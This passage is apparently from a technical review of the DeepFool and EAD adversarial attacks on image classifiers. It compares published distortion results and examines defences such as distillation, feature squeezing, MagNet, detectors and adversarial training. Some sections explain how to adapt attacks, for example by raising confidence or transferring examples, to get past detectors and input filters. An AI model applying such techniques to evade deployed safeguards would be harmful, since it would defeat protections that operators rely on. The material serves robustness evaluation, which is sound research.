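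A second warning sign is an ℓ1 distortion that stays the same as β changes. To test for this, an evaluator can run about 100 images at β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In the published results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 distortion falls by roughly a quarter to two fifths when β rises from 0 to 0.001. If the distortion hardly changes, the code may threshold by αβ or use a plain gradient solver. The pixel scale may also be wrong, since a threshold of 0.001 is far too small to reset any meaningful change on a scale of 0 to 255.

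The third problem is code that returns the last image of a run instead of the best one. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in some attack implementations, and their benchmark avoids it by recording the best adversarial example itself. The mistake would be especially harmful in EAD, because the growing ℓ1 weight can pull the final image back across the decision boundary. Torchattacks and advertorch both save the best adversarial image. With other code, the user can record every successful image during the run and compare the one closest to the original with the returned image. If the returned image is farther from the original or no longer adversarial, the recorded one is the result to report.

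## Success rates and distortions on undefended models

An undefended model is one trained in the ordinary way, with nothing added to resist attacks. DeepFool and EAD fool such models on practically every image, so the original experiments are mainly useful for measuring the size of the changes. How small the changes seem depends heavily on which other attacks each paper compares them with.

### DeepFool on six networks

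Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two networks on each of three datasets. They ran DeepFool on the whole test set (the validation set for ImageNet) and averaged the ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the ℓ2 norm of the image. They report distances but not success rates, because the algorithm stops only when the class changes.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
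|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1% | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | 0.035 | Not tested |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | 0.047 | Not tested |

The average perturbation had a norm about 1/500 (0.19%) of the image's on GoogLeNet and 1/370 on CaffeNet. Both are larger than the 1/1,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write is enough to fool these networks. For a typical pixel value of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, the GoogLeNet average corresponds to a typical change of about 0.001, or a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file.

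More accurate networks were not always more robust. The network with fewer errors had the smaller DeepFool distance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the larger one on MNIST. A coarse attack can also reverse a robustness ranking. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet looks more robust than CaffeNet under the fast gradient sign method but less robust under DeepFool.

DeepFool took between four and ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method. On the fully connected network, DeepFool took 50 milliseconds per image and the fast gradient sign method took 10. On CaffeNet, they took 510 and 50 milliseconds. The method of Szegedy and colleagues took at least 30 times as long as DeepFool on all four smaller networks.

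### Why the gradient sign method looked so poor

For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method with the same step size ε on every image. They chose the smallest ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images. The method therefore changed images that needed only a tiny change as much as images that needed a large one.

Suppose the smallest steps that fool a classifier on ten images are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Fooling it on nine of them with one shared step takes ε = 0.09, so the method's average distance is 0.09. If each of the nine images received its own smallest step, the average would be 0.05. The shared step alone makes the average distance 80% larger. The average also includes the tenth image, even though the attack failed on it.

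Searching separately for each image would have been fairer, but it would not have given a distance for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the method could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε.

The ℓ2 norm also put the method at a disadvantage. The method moves every pixel by the same amount, which suits the ℓ∞ norm but makes the change larger than necessary under ℓ2. A second test used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured distortion as the largest pixel change divided by the largest pixel value in the image.

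| Network | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.015 | 0.028 |

On these four networks, the fast gradient sign method's distances are two to three times DeepFool's under ℓ∞, compared with 3.5 to 5 times under ℓ2. The shared step inflates the ℓ∞ results too, so DeepFool's advantage over a well-tuned gradient sign attack was probably smaller than the ℓ∞ ratios suggest.

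The comparison with the method of Szegedy and colleagues is more informative, because that method searches separately for each image. Its distances were between 4% and 30% larger than DeepFool's. Part of this small gap may come from the choice of target, since their method aims for a chosen wrong class while DeepFool can take whichever class is nearest. The results support the claim that DeepFool matched a much slower attack on small networks, but they give little evidence of how close either attack came to the true minimum.

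### EAD on three datasets

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Carlini and Wagner's network designs, and 100 ImageNet images on Inception-v3. All their attacks were targeted. EAD used β = 0.001, and both EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack ran the full search for c, so neither had more computation.

Their other baselines were one-step and ten-step gradient attacks for each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The next table leaves out the one-step attacks. Each cell gives the average ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortion, in that order, for attacks that target a random wrong class.

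| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 22.46 / 1.972 / 0.514 | 13.62 / 0.392 / 0.044 | 232.2 / 0.705 / 0.030 |
| Ten-step gradient, ℓ1 | 32.94 / 2.606 / 0.591 | 17.53 / 0.502 / 0.055 | 526.4 / 1.609 / 0.054 |
| Ten-step gradient, ℓ2 | 30.32 / 2.410 / 0.561 | 17.12 / 0.489 / 0.054 | 774.1 / 2.358 / 0.086 |
| Ten-step gradient, ℓ∞ | 71.39 / 3.472 / 0.227 | 33.30 / 0.680 / 0.018 | 864.2 / 2.079 / 0.010 |
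| EAD, EN rule | 17.40 / 2.001 / 0.594 | 8.18 / 0.502 / 0.097 | 69.47 / 1.563 / 0.238 |
| EAD, ℓ1 rule | 14.11 / 2.211 / 0.768 | 6.07 / 0.613 / 0.170 | 40.9 / 1.598 / 0.293 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on 100% of the images except the ten-step ℓ1 attack on ImageNet, which reached 77%. In separate tests of β, EAD's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% at some settings. EAD has the smallest ℓ1 distortion on all three datasets, the Carlini-Wagner attack has the smallest ℓ2 distortion, and the ten-step ℓ∞ attack has the smallest ℓ∞ distortion.

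The contrast is greatest on ImageNet, where EAD with the ℓ1 rule produces 82% less ℓ1 distortion than the Carlini-Wagner attack but more than twice the ℓ2 distortion. The largest change to any pixel value rises from about 8 to 75 steps out of 255.

A simple calculation shows how much more concentrated EAD's changes are. If k pixel values all change by the same amount a, the ℓ1 size is k·a and the ℓ2 size is √k·a, so the square of their ratio is k. Real changes are unequal, but the same ratio gives an effective number of changed values. Applied to the averages above, it gives these estimates:

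| Dataset | Values per image | Carlini-Wagner | EAD, ℓ1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 130 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,200 | 98 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 268,203 | 108,000 | 655 |

An ImageNet image has far more pixels that an attack can leave alone, which probably explains why EAD saves the most ℓ1 distortion there.

Chen and colleagues describe the adversarial images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as visually indistinguishable from the originals, and show selected examples. In one, Inception-v3 classifies an ostrich as a safe, a shoe shop or a vacuum, depending on the target. A few selected pictures are weak evidence for ImageNet in general, since a change of 75 steps to an isolated pixel could be visible against a plain background.

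They also argue that EAD's 100% success rate, despite its large ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortions, shows that these two norms are insufficient for evaluating robustness. This conclusion does not follow from results on undefended networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the same networks with less ℓ2 distortion, so an ℓ2 test would already have exposed the weakness. Supporting the claim would require a network that resists small ℓ2 changes but not small ℓ1 changes.

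### Best, average and worst case

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class. A handwritten 4 may need only a small change to pass for a 9 and a much larger one to pass for a 0. Chen and colleagues therefore report three cases. In the best case, they attack every wrong class and keep the result with the least distortion. In the worst case, they keep the result for the hardest class. The average case uses one random wrong class for each image.

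| Dataset | Attack and norm | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.377 | 1.972 | 2.639 |
| MNIST | EAD with ℓ1 rule, ℓ1 | 7.15 | 14.11 | 22.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.209 | 0.392 | 0.546 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD with ℓ1 rule, ℓ1 | 2.60 | 6.07 | 8.99 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.511 | 0.705 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet | EAD with ℓ1 rule, ℓ1 | 22.11 | 40.9 | 100 |

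The choice of target class alone changes EAD's average ℓ1 distortion by a factor of 3 to 4.5. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best case, which uses the easiest target for each image, is equivalent to an untargeted attack because it covers all nine wrong classes. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues tried only nine random classes out of 999. Those nine have less than a 1% chance of including the class with the nearest boundary, so an untargeted attack on Inception-v3 could need much less distortion than the best-case average.

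The success rate of weaker attacks also depends on the choice of target. The one-step ℓ1 attack on MNIST succeeded on 99.9% of images in the best case, 39% in the average case and none in the worst case. EAD succeeded on 100% in all three cases.

Chen and colleagues average the distortion over successful images only, which can make a weak attack look strong. On ImageNet, the one-step ℓ1 attack has an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.187, about a quarter of the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.705. But it succeeded on only 1% of the images, and images that such a crude attack can change successfully are probably unusually easy ones. Averages like these are comparable only if both attacks succeeded on the same images.

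### How strong EAD's competitors were

Chen and colleagues tested the gradient attacks more fairly than Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had. For each image, they tried 1,000 values of ε and kept the smallest that fooled the classifier. The ten-step attacks therefore used 10,000 gradients per image, slightly more than EAD's 9,000.

The ℓ1 versions of the gradient attacks nevertheless performed poorly. They divide the gradient by its ℓ1 norm instead of its ℓ2 norm, which changes the length of a step but not its direction. An efficient ℓ1 step would put most of the change on the most sensitive pixels, as DeepFool's ℓ1 step does in the two-pixel example. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-step ℓ1 attack ended with slightly more ℓ1 distortion than the ten-step ℓ2 attack.

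Its success rate on ImageNet was 77%, probably because the search for ε under ℓ1 stopped at 1,000. The ten-step ℓ2 attack, which had no such limit on ℓ1 size, succeeded on every image with an average ℓ1 distortion of 774, so some images may well have needed more than 1,000.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that EAD with the EN rule produces ℓ1 distortion 47% lower than the ten-step ℓ1 attack on MNIST, 53% lower on CIFAR-10 and 87% lower on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack is the stronger competitor, with lower ℓ1 distortion than the ten-step attack on all three datasets. EAD's reductions relative to Carlini-Wagner are 23%, 40% and 70%. These are still large, but the Carlini-Wagner attack was minimising ℓ2, so the experiment shows EAD's advantage over attacks that were not built to find small ℓ1 changes.

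### Why the two papers' figures do not compare

Chen and colleagues compared EAD only with targeted attacks and left out DeepFool. The two papers' results are hard to compare directly because their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | DeepFool experiment | EAD experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any other class | One chosen wrong class |
| Size of the perturbation | Divided by the size of the image | Absolute |
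| Images | Whole test set, including misclassified images | Sample of correctly classified images |
| ImageNet networks | CaffeNet and GoogLeNet | Inception-v3 |

Different units can make similar distortions look very different. DeepFool's ImageNet result on GoogLeNet is 0.0019, measured relative to the image's ℓ2 length. The Carlini-Wagner result on Inception-v3 is 0.705, about 370 times as large, but it is an absolute ℓ2 distance. An image for Inception-v3 has 268,203 values. If their typical size is 0.5, the image's ℓ2 length is 0.5 × √268,203 ≈ 259, and 0.705 becomes a relative distance of about 0.0027, or about 1.4 times DeepFool's result.

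That remaining factor doesn't show which attack is better, because the Carlini-Wagner attack had the harder task of reaching a chosen target, and the networks differed too. DeepFool's own average was 0.20 on one MNIST network and 0.11 on the other, so changing the network can easily matter more than changing the attack. The DeepFool experiment also included misclassified images, which may lower its averages because a network's predictions are often less confident on images it gets wrong.

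A valid comparison of DeepFool and EAD would use the same network and the same set of correctly classified images. On a ten-class dataset, the evaluator could run EAD against all nine wrong classes, keep the successful adversarial image closest to each original, and report each attack's absolute distortion in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

### Newer networks

All the networks in these two papers predate vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with the attention mechanism used in language models. Later gains in accuracy have not by themselves moved decision boundaries farther from the images. GoogLeNet's relative distance of 0.0019 corresponds to an absolute ℓ2 distance of roughly 0.37, again taking 0.5 as the typical pixel value. In the SuperDeepFool tests of 2023, DeepFool's median distance on ResNet-50, a more accurate network, was 0.31. The small drop means little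 because the GoogLeNet figure is an estimated mean rather than a median, but there is no sign that the distance has grown.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran EAD and many other attacks on seven ImageNet models trained by newer, self-supervised methods, in which a model first learns from images without labels. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained with labels.

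Accuracy averaged over all the attacks ranged from 32.1% to 40.5% for the self-supervised ResNets and was 34.5% for the supervised one. Because these averages combine EAD with fixed-budget attacks, they do not show how much distortion EAD needed. Çağatan and colleagues also list an attack called UAP-DeepFool, which is a universal perturbation built with DeepFool rather than a DeepFool distance for each image.

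They found that the effect of switching from a ResNet to a vision transformer depended on the training method. The switch made models trained with MoCoV3 less robust and models trained with DINO more robust. These findings also combine many attacks, so they do not establish how far a transformer's decision boundaries lie from ordinary images in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. That would require the DeepFool or EAD distance for each image.

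In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) report 83% accuracy under DeepFool for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but that network was adversarially trained and the test added random noise to the images. They tested their ordinarily trained ResNet-18 only against the fast gradient sign method, which reduced its accuracy from 99.26% to 3.37% at ε = 8/255. The 83% result therefore does not suggest that ordinary networks have become harder for DeepFool to fool.

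DeepFool is also still used to measure distance to the decision boundary. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) runs it for up to 100 iterations over ten classes and takes the ℓ2 length of the total perturbation as a network's "worst-case robustness". This length is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the network, so the true worst-case robustness may be lower.

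## Testing distilled models and models with detectors or input filters

Some defences hide a network's gradients, and others check or clean each image before accepting the network's answer. DeepFool and EAD can fail against both kinds even when small adversarial perturbations still exist. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the test did not account for the defence.

### Defensive distillation

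Defensive distillation was one of the first defences to report strong results. It depends on a constant T, the temperature, which divides every logit Zₖ(x) before the softmax:

pₖ(x) = exp(Zₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 100, the earlier example's logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defence has four steps:

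1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, using a high temperature.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and record the probabilities, called soft labels. An image of a 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The last step flattens the gradients. To give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 100, a network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0. At T = 1, those logits give the second class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the third about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero as a 32-bit number. Small changes to the image barely change these probabilities, so their gradients are nearly zero. Carlini and Wagner found that the average ℓ1 norm of the logits in real networks was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

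The original evaluation used JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential pixels one after another. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

### Attacking probabilities or logits

Carlini and Wagner write that DeepFool fails on distilled networks because the gradient of the probabilities is almost always zero. They report no DeepFool success rates or distances for these networks, and no DeepFool run on the logits.

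DeepFool's formula suggests that such a run would work. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, the numerator and the denominator of the step, |f′ⱼ|·w′ⱼ/‖w′ⱼ‖₂², both grow by a factor of 10,000, so the step stays the same. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gap becomes 1,000 and the gradient difference becomes (300, 400), but the step is still (1.2, 1.6). Larger logits alone therefore cannot stop DeepFool, although a distilled network is not an exact scaled copy of an ordinary one, and its boundaries may lie elsewhere.

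The method of Szegedy and colleagues failed for the same reason, and Carlini and Wagner found two ways to fix it. One is to replace the cross-entropy loss with a loss on the logits. The other is to divide the logits by T before the softmax, which undoes the scaling.

These repairs do not make every attack work. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. JSMA fails even when it uses logits, because it gives changes in every class equal importance. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects it, although the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences. DeepFool avoids this problem because it compares the current class with one other class at a time.

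### How much distillation increases the distance

Both the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD fool distilled networks when they use the logit loss. Chen and colleagues tested eleven distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. For random targets, EAD succeeded on every image at every temperature on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the hardest targets, its success rate was at least 99.7%.

The next table gives average distances for random targets at four of the temperatures.

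| Dataset | T | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | EAD with EN rule, ℓ1 | EAD with ℓ1 rule, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.938 | 17.75 | 14.00 |
| MNIST | 10 | 2.183 | 20.50 | 16.16 |
| MNIST | 50 | 2.111 | 21.09 | 17.01 |
| MNIST | 100 | 2.300 | 22.74 | 18.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.358 | 7.47 | 5.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.445 | 9.67 | 6.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.559 | 13.00 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.614 | 15.02 | 9.84 |

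On MNIST, EAD's ℓ1 distance under the EN rule grows by 28% between the lowest and highest distillation temperatures. On CIFAR-10, EAD's distance doubles and the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance grows by 72%.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that a higher temperature does not make a network more robust, because the correlation between temperature and distance was only −0.05. They measured this correlation only on MNIST, and in their CIFAR-10 results the average ℓ2 distance rose from 0.33 on an ordinary network to 0.60 on one distilled at T = 100. Their verdict of "almost no value" for distillation is therefore too harsh for CIFAR-10 if the measure is relative distance.

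The distances are still small. An ℓ2 distance of 0.614 on a CIFAR-10 image equals changing every pixel value by about 3 of the 255 steps in an image file. The distances are also upper bounds, so part of the increase may come from a harder search rather than more distant boundaries. Either way, the fall in JSMA's success rate to 0.5% was a very misleading measure of the defence.

### Transfer and the confidence setting κ

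An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. This transfer attack works poorly at κ = 0, where the search favours images that only just cross the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary is slightly different, and the images often fall short of it. A larger κ requires a larger logit lead for the target class, which pushes the image further past the first boundary.

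Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. Transfer success rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100%.

Chen and colleagues repeated the distillation test with both attacks. The table gives the share of targeted examples that the distilled network also classified as their target class.

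| κ | Random target, Carlini-Wagner | Random target, EAD (EN rule) | Hardest target, Carlini-Wagner | Hardest target, EAD (EN rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| 35 | 84.2% | 87.9% | 30.5% | 47.4% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% | 0.5% | 87.0% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

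EAD's highest success rate is 98.6% for random targets and 87% for the hardest targets, compared with 87.4% and 30.5% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The ℓ1 rule gives nearly the same rates as the EN rule, with maxima of 98.1% for random targets and 85.8% for the hardest.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's 87.4% success rate at κ = 40 conflicts with the 100% that Carlini and Wagner reported for the same setting. Each team trained its own networks, and the two may have counted successes differently. In the newer test, the attack reached 100% at κ = 40 for each image's easiest target.

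The iterated gradient attacks transferred in fewer than 2% of cases, but they would probably have transferred more often with a larger step. For each image, Chen and colleagues used the smallest step that fooled the first network, which is equivalent to κ = 0.

Transfer also requires much more distortion than a direct attack. At κ = 50, EAD's successful transferred examples had an average ℓ2 distortion of 5.76, compared with 2.34 when EAD attacked the distilled network directly. A distortion of 5.76 equals changing every pixel of the digit by about a fifth of the full range. Transfer can therefore show that a defence fails, but it is a poor way to measure the smallest perturbation.

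### Does thresholding explain EAD's lead?

Chen and colleagues attribute EAD's better transfer to shrinkage-thresholding, the step that resets small pixel changes to zero, and for this reason they describe EAD as a more robust version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. But the table shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack transfers slightly more often for random targets between κ = 15 and κ = 30, which suggests that thresholding doesn't help at every confidence level.

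EAD looks better when the attacks are compared at equal distortion than at equal κ, because its images at a given κ are usually closer to the originals. The Carlini-Wagner attack's successful examples at κ = 30 have an average ℓ2 distortion of 4.15 and a transfer rate of 78.1%. Interpolating between EAD's results gives a transfer rate of about 83% at that distortion. This supports a modest advantage for EAD, though the distortion averages cover only the examples that transferred.

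Most of EAD's advantage appears above κ = 40, where the Carlini-Wagner attack gets worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that at high κ the optimiser may fail to find an image with the required lead on the first network, which leaves no image to transfer. The difference between the two attacks' solvers may matter more than the thresholding. The tanh substitution in the Carlini-Wagner attack slows changes to a pixel as it approaches black or white, and at κ = 50 the largest change to a pixel averages 0.95 or more in both attacks. EAD avoids this slowdown because it clips the pixels directly.

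Running EAD with β = 0 and κ = 50 would help settle the question, because it removes the thresholding but keeps EAD's solver. Chen and colleagues do not report that run. Reporting how often each attack succeeds on the first network would also help readers distinguish failed searches from failed transfers.

Testers should try a range of κ values, not just a high one, because EAD's success rate for the hardest targets falls from 87% at κ = 50 to 13.3% at κ = 60. The right range also depends on the scale of the first network's logits. If the logits are 100 times larger, a lead of 40 is a much weaker requirement.

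### Why smallest changes are easy to undo

Input filters alter an image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary is easy to undo, because a small change in the right direction restores the original class.

For one comparison in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) made 25 copies of each adversarial image, added random noise to each copy and took a majority vote among the predicted classes. With noise of ℓ2 size 1, the vote restored the correct class for 97.3% of DeepFool's ImageNet examples. If the boundary near such an image were flat, each noisy copy would have about an even chance of returning to the original class. The high rate suggests that the boundary curves around the image, leaving it in a narrow pocket of the wrong class.

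The same vote restored only 57.6% of DeepFool's MNIST examples, but 99.9% of the Carlini-Wagner ones. DeepFool went much further past the boundary on MNIST. An iterated gradient attack needed an average ℓ2 change of about 0.18 to undo DeepFool's examples, which is 10% of DeepFool's own perturbation, but only 0.0006 to undo the Carlini-Wagner examples. Random noise of size 1 moves a 784-pixel image by only about 0.04 in any single direction, so it often cannot cover a distance of 0.18. DeepFool's examples can therefore be harder to filter because it overestimates the minimum change.

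Other filters did worse, even against attacks that weren't designed to get past them. Morimoto and colleagues cite earlier results in which JPEG compression restored none of the Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from images, restored 62% on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10.

### Feature squeezing, MagNet and local intrinsic dimensionality

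In 2018, researchers used stronger attack settings, including higher values of κ, to test three better-known defences. Pin-Yu Chen, one of EAD's developers, took part in all three studies.

Feature squeezing, from Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), compares the network's predictions before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The defence flags the image if the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary is likely to change class when simplified, so the defence is likely to flag it. A high-confidence adversarial image can keep its wrong class in both versions, so the predictions agree and the defence accepts it.

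*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising κ in EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack produced examples that could bypass the detector with little visible distortion. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had already defeated feature squeezing with an attack that accounted for its simplification steps.

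MagNet, from Meng and Chen (2017), uses autoencoders trained to reconstruct ordinary images. Its detector flags images that the autoencoders reconstruct poorly. For each accepted image, the classifier receives the reconstruction, which should lie closer to ordinary images. Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker would not know which autoencoder was in use, and proposed choosing one at random from a collection.

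Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made EAD examples on the undefended classifier and passed them to the defended one. The attack used no information about MagNet, yet many examples got past it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. High-confidence Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 examples had succeeded much less often in the same setting. This is better evidence for the value of ℓ1 attacks than EAD's success on undefended networks, because here the choice of norm changed whether the defence appeared robust. ℓ2 attacks can still break MagNet, as Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 by training their own autoencoders and making examples that fooled the classifier whichever autoencoder was used.

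Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) compute it from the activations in each layer of the network. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest ordinary images, in increasing order, the estimate is

LID = −[ (1/k)·Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) ]⁻¹

Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.4, while distances of 3.5, 3.8 and 4, with no close neighbour, give about 16. Adversarial examples tended to have higher estimates than ordinary images, so Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell them apart.

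Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that the detector's performance depended heavily on κ. It also performed poorly when trained on examples with mixed confidence levels and when tested on examples transferred from another network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that attackers could evade the detector with high-confidence examples, without special knowledge of it. In both studies, the detector had learned to recognise the attack settings it was trained on more than adversarial examples in general.

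### What a detector's accuracy leaves out

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018) tested their detectors against DeepFool. One detector smooths the network's internal features across similar images and retrains the last layer on the smoothed features. It flags an image if the original and retrained layers predict different classes.

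They tested the detector on 2,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 2,000 DeepFool examples. With the best settings, it caught about 84% of the DeepFool examples, and about 93% of the images it flagged were adversarial. Without the smoothing, it caught 69% of the DeepFool examples. The detector did worse against another standard attack, an iterated gradient attack, catching only 66% to 69% of those examples.

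The 93% also depends on the equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. That figure implies that the detector flagged about 6% of ordinary digits. If only one image in a hundred were adversarial, about 88% of the alarms would be false. DeepFool attacked only the original network, with no step to keep the retrained layer in agreement with it.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adapted test counts an attack as successful only if it fools the whole system. If the system includes a filter, the attack must change the class predicted after filtering. If it includes a detector, a flagged image counts as a failed attack. The reported distance then applies to the system that people would use.

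If an input filter is differentiable, the tester can treat it as the first layer of the network and run DeepFool or EAD on the combination. Otherwise, a simpler test is to make high-confidence adversarial examples on the unfiltered network and pass them through the filtered one. To test a detector, the tester can add a penalty to EAD's loss that gets smaller as the detector rates the image less likely to be adversarial.

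DeepFool has no κ, but replacing |f′ⱼ| with |f′ⱼ| + κ in the step formula adds one. Each step is then sized to give a rival class a lead of κ instead of a tie, and the loop must continue until a rival class has that lead. In the earlier example, κ = 5 changes the step from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.8, 2.4). The perturbation is 50% longer because it has to move the image further past the boundary.

### A 2026 defence that attacks the attacked image

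As their main defence, Morimoto and colleagues propose attacking an adversarial image again to recover its correct class. A detector first identifies the image as adversarial. A second attack, which can be DeepFool, then changes the image until the classifier assigns it a different class, and the system reports that class. If the adversarial image lies just past the decision boundary, the nearest other class is usually the original one.

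The method recovered the correct class for 94% to 98% of DeepFool examples on MNIST and at least 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the attack at Foolbox's default settings. These rates are for the case where the detector has already caught every example. In tests with a real detector, Morimoto and colleagues used four other attacks instead of DeepFool.

False alarms also reduced accuracy in those tests, because when the detector wrongly flags an ordinary image, the second attack replaces a correct class with a wrong one. The system classified between 83% and 96% of ordinary images correctly, depending on the detector and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the detector that gave the fewest false alarms caught only 77.5% of adversarial examples on average.

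None of the experiments used an attack designed around the defence. Such an attack could push the image further past the boundary than DeepFool does. Suppose a single pixel, with no limits on its value, determines the class: A below 1, B from 1 to 3, and C above 3. Starting from 0, DeepFool stops at about 1.02, and the defence's second attack returns the pixel to A. If the first attack continues to 2.5, the nearest boundary is at 3, so the defence reports C. A detector that looks for images close to a boundary would also be less likely to flag 2.5 than 1.02.

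The targeted tests by Morimoto and colleagues suggest that real networks behave similarly. On ImageNet, the defence failed on less than 1% of untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples. When the attack aimed for the class the network ranked fifth, the defence failed on 17% to 19%, and the average ℓ2 distortion rose only from 0.154 to 0.201. An attacker who tried several targets for each image and kept one that the defence got wrong would probably do better. The high recovery rates apply only to attackers who do not know about the defence until someone tests the detector and relabelling step together against that attack, or against EAD with a range of κ values.

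## Testing adversarially trained models

Defensive distillation mainly flattens a network's gradients, whereas adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary further from the images. At each training step, an attack perturbs the current batch of images, and the network learns to classify the perturbed versions correctly. With θ for the network's weights, y for the correct class and J for the training loss, the aim is to

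minimise over θ the average over all images of max J(x + r, y, θ), where r can be any perturbation with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack has to approximate it. Madry and colleagues, who framed the problem this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent from random starting points. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes their defence as the only one that had proved somewhat robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

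Because EAD has no distortion limit, a test of an adversarially trained network should report the distance between the original and altered images, or the accuracy that remains at a stated distortion limit.

### Why resistance in one norm may not carry over

The attack used in training keeps changes within a limit in one norm, but limits in other norms allow very different changes. On an MNIST digit, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 lets all 784 pixels change by 0.3, for a total ℓ1 size of 235. It rules out turning a single black pixel white, which has an ℓ1 size of only 1, so training under this limit never includes that change.

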